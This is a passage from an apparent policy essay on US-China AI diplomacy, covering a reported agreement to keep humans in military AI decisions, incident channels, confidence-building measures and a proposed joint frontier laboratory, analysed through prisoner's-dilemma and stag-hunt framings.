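The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

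None of these announcements limits compute, capability, speed or any other quantity of AI. Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, did not regard the dialogue and incident channel as arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries or provide for verification. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concluded from the September visit that neither government intends to slow down.

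### What could weaken the comparison

A shared fear of losing control is the most direct way to make rank matter less, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. Chinese officials have expressed related concerns for years. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Zhang and Du note that both countries have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

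But the two governments may not fear the same thing. Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's security and rule. Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. When an AI agent breaks into a well-defended network, officials may raise their estimates of both the risk and the value of dominance. In the model above, if the chance of losing control rises from 10 to 30 percent but the value of dominance rises from 10 to 15, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

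*Confidence-building measures* require less agreement. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. Their arsenals kept growing, but each had better ways to avoid starting a war by accident. Bessent said the AI incident channel was similarly meant to move "from opaque to more transparency".

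Such measures could help most in a stag hunt, where a country may need only moderate confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Thorbecke proposes that each side learn what the other fears about AI and how it is managing those risks. This is probably safer than exchanging test scores, which could alarm whichever country was behind. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions also avoids the problem of who is ahead, because both countries can obey it however far apart their models are.

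*How Trump should approach AI talks with China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, acknowledges that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but rates its willingness to make and keep robust commitments as low. Such doubts are a stronger objection to a ceiling than to a hotline, which is useful to both countries even if neither trusts the other.

The country that is behind could also receive something in return for restraint. If a deal raised the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 8, it would be worth more than racing alone, which brings 7 in the original prisoner's dilemma. The benefits might include access to better models, help with AI safety or a growing share of the world's chips. In 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier, with control and the tax revenue from its profits split equally. Both countries would get the most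 powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have to accept being behind.

For a joint laboratory to work, the leading country would have to give up part of its lead, and many American officials regard that lead as the purpose of their policy. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every secret project in both countries, or each government would suspect the other of withholding its best work.
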